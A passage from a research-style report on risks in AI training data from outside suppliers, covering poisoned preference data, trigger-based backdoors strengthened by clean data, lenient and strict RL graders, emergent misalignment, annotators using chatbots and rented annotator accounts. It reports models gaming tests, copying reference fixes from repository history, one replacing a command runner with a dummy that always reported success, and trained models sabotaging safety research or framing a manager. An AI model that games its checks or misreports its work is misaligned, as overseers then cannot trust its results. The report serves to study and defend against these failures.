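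The method works best when the attacker has targeted the influential comparisons. But it also discards honest judgments between very different answers, which may be some of the most useful in the dataset, and the developer has to guess K. The tests used three public preference datasets but mostly simplified models, so they provide little evidence of how the defense would perform on a full language model.

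### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where mixing a bad batch of training data with good data strengthened the bad batch's effect. They had a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt came from a user named Michael. Another copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 normal lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

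Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so longer training does not explain the difference. Google's smaller Gemma 3 model went from 0% to 98.7%.

A preference for German can pass from one copy of a model to another through lists of numbers only because both copies began as the same model. To use this method, a supplier would need access to the customer's model or to one with the same starting weights. Other versions of the effect don't require this. In one, the poison was 600 answers giving bird names that have been out of use since the 19th century, and the planted behavior was to write like someone from that period. With the poison alone, at most 10% of answers to Michael showed this behavior. With 20,000 modern bird names added, the rate was 72% for Qwen and 77% for Gemma, although Clarke and colleagues consider the model that judged these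 answers lenient.

Their explanation is that the poisoned batch is ambiguous. Every example contains both the task and the name, so training could link the odd behavior to either. It favors the task, which is the more prominent feature, and since ordinary conversations don't involve lists of numbers, the behavior never appears. Clean examples show the task without the behavior, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues put this into a formula for the share of the behavior that the trigger brings out:

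1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data that matches the poisoned task. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% with no clean data, 63% with 5,000 matching clean examples and 76% with 100,000. The term c/p limits the result, so with 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data raises it above about 6%. Qwen likewise needed about 500 poisoned lists before it learned anything.

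Clarke and colleagues also tested a more worrying behavior. They trained Qwen on examples of reward hacking that included an instruction openly asking for it, a technique meant to stop the habit from spreading to other situations. They then asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, meaning ones that express harmful aims or values. The rate was 4.3% before this training and 6.7% after training only on reward hacking, measured with the instruction present. When clean examples replaced four-fifths of the reward hacking ones, the rate was 15.7% with the instruction and 4.5% with an ordinary one. This effect is much smaller than the German one, but here the clean data replaced poisoned data, so the model behaved worse with the instruction present despite having seen fewer bad examples.

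A developer might train a small test model on a new supplier's batch, find nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create the backdoor by merging the batch with honest work of the same kind from other suppliers. Testing the merged data would reveal the backdoor only if the tests happened to include the trigger. Automated screening of the text can also miss harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

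Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source of a batch, such as names or fixed templates, before merging it with others. Removing the names in the German experiment eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried, but they knew the names were the trigger. They have not tested whether a developer who didn't know the trigger could do the same, or whether the effect occurs in language models larger than the two small ones they used.

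## Tests of faulty or hostile training environments

An RL environment can do more kinds of damage than a file of labels because it determines which attempts earn a reward and runs as a program on the developer's machines. Training rewards cheating if the environment's grader is too lenient, and discourages correct work if the grader is too strict. Malicious code in the environment can also attack the developer directly. Auditors have found many graders that are too lenient or too strict, nearly all of them apparently because of honest mistakes. The evidence on deliberate sabotage comes from experiments.

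### How one coding task works

The best-studied environments come from SWE-bench, a public collection of tasks based on real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how they work. One task is based on a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's login function queried the database even when there was no username. The model receives the bug report and a copy of Django from just before the fix. It can read files, run commands and change code, but it can't see the tests used to score its work.

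When the model finishes, the grader runs two sets of tests. The first set contains tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. In this case, one test might call the login function without a username and check that no query follows. The second set contains tests that already pass and should still pass after the fix, so they catch a repair that breaks something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. The human-written reference fix was a two-line check that makes the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

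A project's files normally come with its history, a record of every change (or commit) programmers have made. If whoever packages the task forgets to delete the commits made after the bug report, the reference fix is still in the container. The model can find it, copy it and pass every test. Training then makes the model more likely to search the history next time. If the environment has internet access, the model can also find the fix on the web.

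*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's study from the coding-tool company Cursor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. When Jain removed the repositories' history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Opus had looked up answers to about 55% of all the tasks, so the 14-point drop suggests it could probably have solved most of those tasks itself. In training, it would still have been rewarded for looking up the answers.

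SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later commits. The research group Epoch AI takes the same precaution when it runs these tasks and also blocks network access, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Neither measure helps if a model has memorized the fix from its training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the reference fix exactly when given part of the Django report.

### How often graders are wrong

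Graders are often too strict because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular solution. In one SWE-bench task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the task describes one bug but the tests check for three fixes, because the original programmers fixed three bugs at once.

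OpenAI found these examples in an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that demanded unstated details or checked for features the task never mentioned. The audit covered only tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently, so the rate for the full set is probably lower. Even if every other task is sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the set, well above the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. Three developers had checked each task before it entered the set, so a supplier's assurance that experts have reviewed its tasks is weak protection.

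OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI, itself a data supplier, makes the benchmark, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some graders were too strict and others too lenient. The engineers who reviewed the tasks said the main fault was tests that checked too little in 9.4% of the set, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's AI-assisted review.

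Auditors look for lenient graders by asking a model to cheat. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude models for code changes that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing change and the reference fix to see whether they behaved differently. Some supposed cheats turned out to be real solutions. On one Django task, both of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts to cheat matched the reference fix except for a trivial difference in wording.

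Sonnet 4 fooled the grader on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Both had seen part of the reference fix, which a model in training normally wouldn't. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%, or 10.2% counting only differences on cases that the bug report mentions. The percentage of tasks that are "hackable" therefore means little without knowing the attacker and what counts as cheating.

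Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, ran a larger audit of 1,860 tasks in which a model works at a command line. They asked three leading models to cheat without showing them the graders' code. On 22% of the tasks, at least one model succeeded. The share was 53% in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare models.

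Lenient graders may do the most harm on hard tasks. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, had a language model judge 10 model configurations' attempts at 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The benchmark's own graders had accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. At those rates, if a model truly solves half of its attempts, about 10% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If it solves only 5%, 68% of the rewarded attempts are wrong, because there are many more wrong attempts for the grader to accept.

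This also undermines a common way of choosing tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time, but lenient graders would give a task it can never solve a pass rate of 8.5%, enough to qualify. The calculation assumes that graders are equally lenient on easy and hard tasks, so it probably overstates the problem. In each of Rajan's runs, Sonnet 5.5 failed to get past about a third of the graders, either honestly or by cheating.

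Rajan also checked data that developers had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. They had kept only attempts that passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these passing attempts that differed from the reference fix, and a language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. The rate was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a sample from a third, which NVIDIA released. One wrong solution recognized the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a table. Another removed two security checks from code that issues access tokens.

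These audits cover tasks that anyone can download, but outsiders rarely get to inspect the environments that suppliers sell privately. The private environments may be better, because buyers pay for quality checks, or worse, because fewer people examine them.

### What models learn from cheating

A lenient grader may do more than teach a model to cheat on similar tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in coding environments from the company's own production training, and told them about loopholes through the prompt or extra training documents. The models learned to cheat, and they also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research in unrelated tests, according to the summary in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026). Researchers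 use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior that results from training on a narrow fault.

Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, adding more varied safety training through RLHF, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, which Clarke and colleagues also used, the training prompt openly permits cheating so that the habit is less likely to spread.

Earlier in 2025, Taylor and colleagues found a similar effect without reinforcement learning. For *School of Reward Hacks*, they fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which an assistant games how its work is scored, often on tasks unrelated to computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the models then cheated on new, more realistic tasks, and some became misaligned in other ways.

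Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one test, the model works for a trading firm and learns that its role will grow if the firm catches one more human manager breaking the rules. A small Olmo model that had learned to cheat from documents framed a manager in 65% of trials, compared with 39% in a second training run with the same settings. The two runs averaged only 12.8% and 10.0% across all the tests, and a comparison model that couldn't cheat in training also drifted slightly toward misbehavior. Inoculation prompting brought no clear benefit.

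Inoculation prompting worked much better for Jose and Stastny (2026) in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and described the available cheats in the prompt. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. With inoculation prompts, the scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

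Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, but after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. So a developer can't treat a model's stated beliefs as evidence that a faulty environment will do no wider harm. Inoculation prompts can also create a risk, since they became a trigger for misbehavior in Clarke and colleagues' experiment.

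Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment after training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on many kinds of coding environments with loopholes, leaving the models to discover the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. It even replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models cheated more in some unfamiliar environments, but their scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests stayed near zero, even when the prompt told them that cheating was evil.

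When a developer buys a defective environment, nobody tells the model where the loopholes are, much as in Yudelson and Ivanov's tests. That is some reason to expect less harm than Anthropic found. But Anthropic's environments were probably more realistic, and models may pick up hints from web pages about reward hacking. Both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models also became misaligned when fine-tuned on bad examples.

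The evidence that cheating itself spreads is more consistent. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models trained on some exploits became more likely to use others they had not been trained on, although Qwen models did so only when asked to cheat. Cheating has also spread in commercial training. According to *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai disclosed that its GLM-5.2 model learned to read protected files and probe hidden tests during reinforcement learning. Z.ai added a filter and an AI judge to suppress this behavior, but it persisted on SWE-bench Pro.

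It is less clear whether lenient graders also make models less capable. Rajan cites an experiment on basic Python problems in which leaky tests changed the model's later score by only 0.20 points.

### Repairing graders

Many cheats work because the model and the grader share a workspace, so the model can edit the tests or replace a program that the grader relies on. Zeng and colleagues first moved the grader into a separate container and copied only the model's output into it. One AI agent with access to the grader's code then looked for remaining loopholes, and another repaired them. The system kept a repair only if it passed a review, known good solutions still passed, and a fresh attempt at the task succeeded.

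GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly weak model, made the repairs, and Zeng and colleagues tested them against stronger models. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 command-line tasks.

| Stage | Honest attempts that passed | Cheating that worked, grader's code hidden | Cheating that worked, grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate grader | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
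| After repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

With the grader's code hidden, the two steps together blocked most cheating while rejecting only slightly more honest work. When the model could read the code, 63.1% of its attempts to cheat still worked. Even with the code hidden, reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to find any remaining loopholes, and then makes the cheats it finds more common. A cheat with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.99^64) of appearing at least once in 64 attempts.

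Automated repairs can also introduce new faults. In Rajan's first experiments, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block cheats also rejected the reference fix. An AI judge reported that seven of eight faulty tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs. Rajan later ran each new test and accepted it only if the reference fix passed and the wrong solution failed. This method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B.

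Human repair is slow and misses some flaws. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan still found ways to cheat on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. The maintainers' work averaged about 33 minutes for each task in the original set. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, which would take roughly 140 years of full-time work at the same pace.

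Automated screening costs far less. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for under $15. At that rate, 500,000 tasks would cost about $150,000. Their system also found 83.3% of the faults that experts had identified in one set. A buyer could use it to decide which tasks to examine more closely.

### Sabotage and malicious code

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with 200 poisoned tasks, about 2% of the training set, without changing the grader. A buyer who inspected only the grader's code would therefore have missed the backdoor.

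An honest supplier could also pass on data that someone else has poisoned. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an attacker who tampers with a web page or tool that an agent uses while recording training demonstrations. In the experiment's design, a 5% tampering rate puts 200 poisoned demonstrations into a set of 4,000.

Accidental faults are so common that they would make sabotage hard to detect. Suppose a supplier delivers 10,000 tasks, and 22% have lenient graders by accident, the rate that Zeng and colleagues found. If someone sabotages the graders of 200 sound tasks, the rate rises to 24%. An estimate from 100 random tasks could easily be off by eight percentage points either way, so it would not reveal the change. It may also be hard to tell from an individual fault whether it was deliberate. The solution that removed security checks from access-token code is just what an attacker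 might want a model to learn, but nothing suggests that anyone planned it.

Malicious code in a training environment could do harm before any model is trained in it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) lists seven well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, whose containers gave the agent full administrator rights and unrestricted network access. The study was about cheating by models, but a supplier's malicious code could use the same access to steal data or try to reach other machines.

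There appears to be no public report of malicious code in an RL environment that a supplier sold or shared. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the audits described here looked for bad graders rather than malware, and a developer that found malware in a private purchase might well not disclose it.

The nearest documented parallel comes from ordinary software packages. The security company StepSecurity reports that on June 8, 2026, a version of the machine learning package ensmallen was found to contain malware that ran silently as soon as a program imported it. Several packages for biology research carried the same malware. Cisco Talos' *The serpent's tongue* warns that some malicious Python packages can run without being imported. A supplier that builds its environments from public packages could therefore deliver malware without knowing it.

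## Measurements of careless and AI-written annotation

Annotators can also spoil training data without meaning harm, by guessing, rushing or passing the work to a chatbot. A chatbot's work is often fluent and on time, so a supplier may unknowingly sell it as human judgment. The developer then trains its model partly on another model's output.

### How many annotators use chatbots

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of AI use by crowd workers. In June 2023 they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website for small online jobs, $1 each to summarize the abstracts of medical papers. They got 46 usable summaries from 44 workers.

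The researchers trained a small model to detect AI-written summaries, using examples whose origin they knew. The human examples came mostly from a study done before ChatGPT existed, and ChatGPT wrote the AI examples from the same instructions the workers received. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on examples not used in training. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely AI than human, and assigned 15 of the 46 (33%) at least a 98% probability of being AI-written. Because the sample was so small, the confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%.

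The web page also recorded what workers typed and pasted, which gave a separate check. All 15 of the summaries that the classifier was surest about contained pasted text. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier rated all five as human. This is only weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags human work, because one that wrongly flagged a third of human summaries would still rate all five as human about 13% of the time.

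A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, repeated the task some weeks later with 161 workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, and estimated AI use at 33 to 35%. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. AI use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the instructions told workers not to use a chatbot and the abstract appeared as an image, so they couldn't copy its text. Asking workers afterward was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 whom the strictest checks caught admitted using AI.

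The researchers chose summarizing partly because it is easy to hand to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, instead used a five-minute survey about drones, which they ran in July and August 2025. They flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged none of them.

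Prolific funded a study that found far less AI-written text. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that under 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably didn't write, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific sells access to survey takers, and outside researchers can't test its detector. The study mainly targeted software that completes whole surveys, so it may have missed people who paste in a few AI-written answers. That could explain much of the gap between its MTurk figure and Xu and Malkin's.

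The rate varies widely with the workforce and the task, so none of these numbers can be used as an estimate for Mercor or Surge. Annotators there sign contracts and have their work reviewed, which may discourage AI use. But a signed promise not to use AI doesn't always prevent it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines applications to an American master's program that required applicants to declare that they had not used AI. A commercial detector classified at least one essay as mostly AI-written for 56% of applicants in 2025.

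The public evidence of AI use at the large suppliers is testimony. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. One said that people use AI "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. Some of these projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, and nobody has published how many of them the suppliers have caught using AI.

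### Detecting AI-written work

In 2023, the commercial detector GPTZero recognized only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had made with ChatGPT. Detectors are now much better at telling purely human text from purely AI text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and its competitor Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on a set written by recent models. However, a detector that wrongly flags up to about 1.5% of human texts could still score perfectly on 200 of them. At a rate of 1.5%, it would wrongly flag 15,000 of every million human-written answers.

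Mixed authorship is harder to detect. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, too early to have been written with a chatbot. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract or write a new one from the article, then ran the results through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors.

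| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Abstract polished by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% |

A supplier using these tools would therefore catch most annotators who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged, but almost none who use a humanizer. It would also catch many who wrote their own answer and asked a chatbot to improve the English. Some projects forbid this editing too, but it does much less damage to the data, since the judgment is still the annotator's.

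Human reviewers are not clearly better than detectors. Shown one AI essay and one human essay, the admissions staff in Isley and colleagues' study would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nevertheless, according to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers on OpenAI projects should not use detectors, because they are unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern of a person's work. Security may be another reason, since pasting confidential work into an outside detector discloses it to another company.

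Reviewers also look for people who finish very quickly, but in Xu and Malkin's survey the suspected AI users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, but the survey provides no evidence that AI users finish faster.

Text detectors don't help with preference data, because a click on answer A looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it. The supplier has to watch the annotator work or make cheating harder. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

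### Spam on Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed public account of bad work at a large supplier is a 2025 Inc. magazine investigation based on Scale AI's internal documents and interviews with former contractors. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarizes it. Specialists in Scale's Bulba Experts program were supposed to help train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with "spam", the documents' term for gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

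A former manager who approved contributors' work said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients required, and that Scale once moved 800 spammers into the manager's team at once. Many spammers got paid, and some whom Scale removed came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Scale responded by barring people from certain countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, and by advising supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a detector of AI-written text.

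A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be largely true. The documents are good evidence that Scale received a lot of spam, but they don't show what share of submissions was spam or how much of it Google trained on.

### Wrong answers from experts

Experts working in good faith make mistakes too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, collected very hard questions from academics and other specialists to test AI models. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and its own software. It concluded that published research directly contradicted about 29% (±3.7 percentage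 points) of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

The organizers then ran their own check and revised their paper. They estimated the error rate for a similar set of questions at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as wrong. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must disagree before an answer counts as an error. A conflict with the literature also doesn't prove an answer wrong, because papers contain mistakes too. But even 18% is a high error rate for an answer key.

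The organizers' selection method probably made this worse. They kept questions that leading models failed, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the organizers would keep 19 sound questions and all five faulty ones, so 21% of the final set would have wrong keys.

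### Gold questions

Suppliers can't have an expert recheck everything, so they estimate each annotator's accuracy from gold questions, whose answers they already know. The estimate is rough at first. If the pass mark is 90%, an annotator whose true accuracy is 80% has a 21% chance of getting at least 18 of the first 20 gold questions right, and one whose true accuracy is 95% has an 8% chance of failing. If one item in 20 is a gold question, an annotator has to label 400 items before the supplier has even this rough estimate.

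Gold questions stop working when annotators can recognize them, for instance because the questions repeat or someone has posted them in a chat group. When the answer key is wrong, they penalize annotators who answer correctly. Gold questions also need clear answers, so chatbots tend to get them right. Xu and Malkin gave their survey's comprehension question to three leading chatbots, and all three answered correctly.

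However, only 67.4% of the people they suspected of using AI answered that question correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. These people had probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. A simple check can therefore still catch careless people, but not someone who gives every question to the chatbot.

### Agreement between annotators

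When items have no known answer, suppliers can have two people label the same items and see how often they agree, though the raw percentage can be misleading.

| | Second annotator: safe | Second annotator: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: safe** | 83 | 7 |
| **First annotator: unsafe** | 7 | 3 |

They agree on 86 answers, which sounds good. But each of them calls 90% of the answers safe, so they would often agree even if they labeled at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

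κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.86, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both annotators had called half the answers unsafe, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same observed agreement of 0.86 would give a kappa of 0.72.

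A supplier can't tell from a low kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, whether the annotators were careless or were careful but interpreted a vague instruction differently. A high kappa is more dangerous, because annotators can agree on a wrong answer, and will often do so if they use the same chatbot.

For example, suppose annotators choose between two answers, each option is the better one half the time, and honest annotators are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two honest annotators agree on 68% of items, so kappa is 0.36. Now suppose half the annotators start pasting choices from one chatbot that is right 70% of the time. Two chatbot users always agree, and a chatbot user and an honest annotator agree 62% of the time. Across all pairs, agreement rises to 73% and kappa to 0.46, which the supplier would see as an improvement, even though average accuracy falls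 from 80% to 75%.

AI-written answers tend to be alike. In the Prolific experiments, summaries that the classifier attributed to AI scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for human ones. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI responses, 16 named a scientist or technologist, including six that named Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 responses named a scientist or technologist. These results are about written answers, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with ratings to know how much kappa is inflated in practice.

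The AI summaries also kept more of the abstracts' important keywords than the human summaries (40.1% compared with 31.2%). An annotator who relies on a chatbot may therefore score higher than honest colleagues on a quality check as well as on agreement.

### Models of each worker's reliability

A supplier with several labels per item can give more weight to its better annotators. The classic method, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the right answers and the annotators' accuracy together. It starts by treating the majority's choice for each item as correct. It then scores each annotator against those choices, recalculates the answers with more weight on annotators who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

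In the simplest version, with two possible answers, an annotator with accuracy a gets a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). The weight is 2.20 at 90% accuracy and 0.41 at 60%, so one annotator who is 90% accurate outvotes five who are 60% accurate. Weighting votes this way can recover good labels from a pool of mostly poor annotators, which a simple majority vote can't do.

The method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. With the same chatbot and honest annotators as before, if three of the five people labeling each item use the chatbot, their shared answer is always the majority. The first round therefore scores them as 100% accurate and the two honest annotators as 62% accurate. The next round gives the chatbot users' labels even more weight, and the honest annotators end up with almost no influence, although they are more accurate.

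Gold questions can correct this if they are as hard for the chatbot as the real work. The supplier would then find that its three top annotators are right only 70% of the time. It could also look for annotators who make the same mistakes, since honest annotators are unlikely to give the same wrong answer on an unambiguous item.

### Pay, deadlines and instructions

In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, American data workers complained of low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear standards for judging their work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found British advertisements for Scale's Outlier platform that offered less than the minimum wage. Chinese platforms often pay only after the work passes a check, so people can spend hours on tasks and earn nothing, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian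 research center.

Such terms could lead to poor work because, at a fixed price per item, anything that saves time raises hourly earnings. In the Prolific experiments, workers who admitted using AI took 21.9% less time, which would raise their hourly pay by about 28%. Paying only for accepted work removes the reward for obvious junk, but workers still get paid for chatbot answers that pass the check.

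Contractors also have motives other than money. The one who shared a termination letter with Cox described needing "a little boost" and finding no joy in the work. Another, who had trained models for several companies, admitted sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst one. Deliberately picking the worst answer is sabotage, though this contractor apparently did it out of resentment rather than as part of a plan.

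It's unclear whether better pay would help, because none of these studies varied pay while keeping the work and the workers the same. Veselovsky and colleagues paid about $15 an hour by their own estimate and still found heavy AI use. Xu and Malkin paid that rate on both platforms and flagged ten times as many people on MTurk as on Prolific, so pay can't explain that difference. A supplier could test this by randomly assigning annotators on one project to different pay rates and comparing their accuracy on fresh gold questions.

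## Identity fraud and state-linked workers

A supplier that tracks annotators' accuracy does so by account, and the person who passed the identity check may have sold or lent the account to someone else. The new user may be someone in a poorer country who wants better pay, or a worker for a hostile state such as North Korea. Reporters have documented the trade in annotation accounts. American court records describe North Korean identity fraud in detail, but there is much less evidence of North Koreans working at AI data suppliers.

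### How annotators rent accounts

In account renting, someone other than the verified holder of an annotator account does the work. AlgorithmWatch's undercover investigation *Scams and Shadow Workers* looked mainly at Outlier, a Scale AI platform. New annotators there give a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details, and usually link a PayPal account. Outlier bases pay on customary rates in each country, so the same work earns more through a European or American account.

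The reporters invented a Spaniard called Bartolome and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members that advertised verified accounts. A broker with a Kenyan phone number began opening an Outlier account in Bartolome's name through a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through a household connection, in this case one in Spain. Platforms can recognize and block the addresses of commercial VPNs, but a residential proxy's address looks like any other home's. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of Bartolome's ID, so the test doesn't show whether the application would have succeeded. The broker claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day.

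Another seller asked $70 for a European account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. After taking the money, the seller demanded another $30 and then another $50, and never delivered the account. Some of the advertised accounts may therefore not exist.

Lending accounts seems to work better than selling them. The reporters posed as an account owner in Romania, offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work, and discussed the offer with six people in Kenya. One said that the Canadian owner of another account paid 50%. Another showed records of work on an Italian account, including the proxy address.

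A 40% share of $35 an hour is $14, which leaves $21 for the owner, who does none of the work. The Kenyans who labeled video for Chinese companies earned as little as 45 cents an hour. The $35 figure comes from the seller who cheated the reporters, but even at a much lower rate, a 40% share would be well above 45 cents.

Country restrictions add to the demand for false identities. When Scale's older platform, Remotasks, left Kenya in March 2024, many experienced annotators lost legitimate access to the work. Outlier's app rejects Nigerian phone numbers at registration, according to Techsoma, an African technology site, and Nigerians get around this with VPNs and foreign SIM cards. A supplier that bars a country may end up with some of the same people under false names, and know less about them than before.

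Outlier gave no direct answer when AlgorithmWatch asked whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it watches behavior for signs of fraud. These checks catch some people. One Kenyan who managed a team of annotators complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of the team's accounts, and couldn't work out how it had recognized them.

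A team with 40 accounts could also sway majority votes. If all 40 belonged to a specialist pool of 100 and three accounts chosen at random judged each item, the team would hold the majority on 35% of items. Nothing suggests, though, that this team wanted to influence a model.

### How the North Korean scheme works

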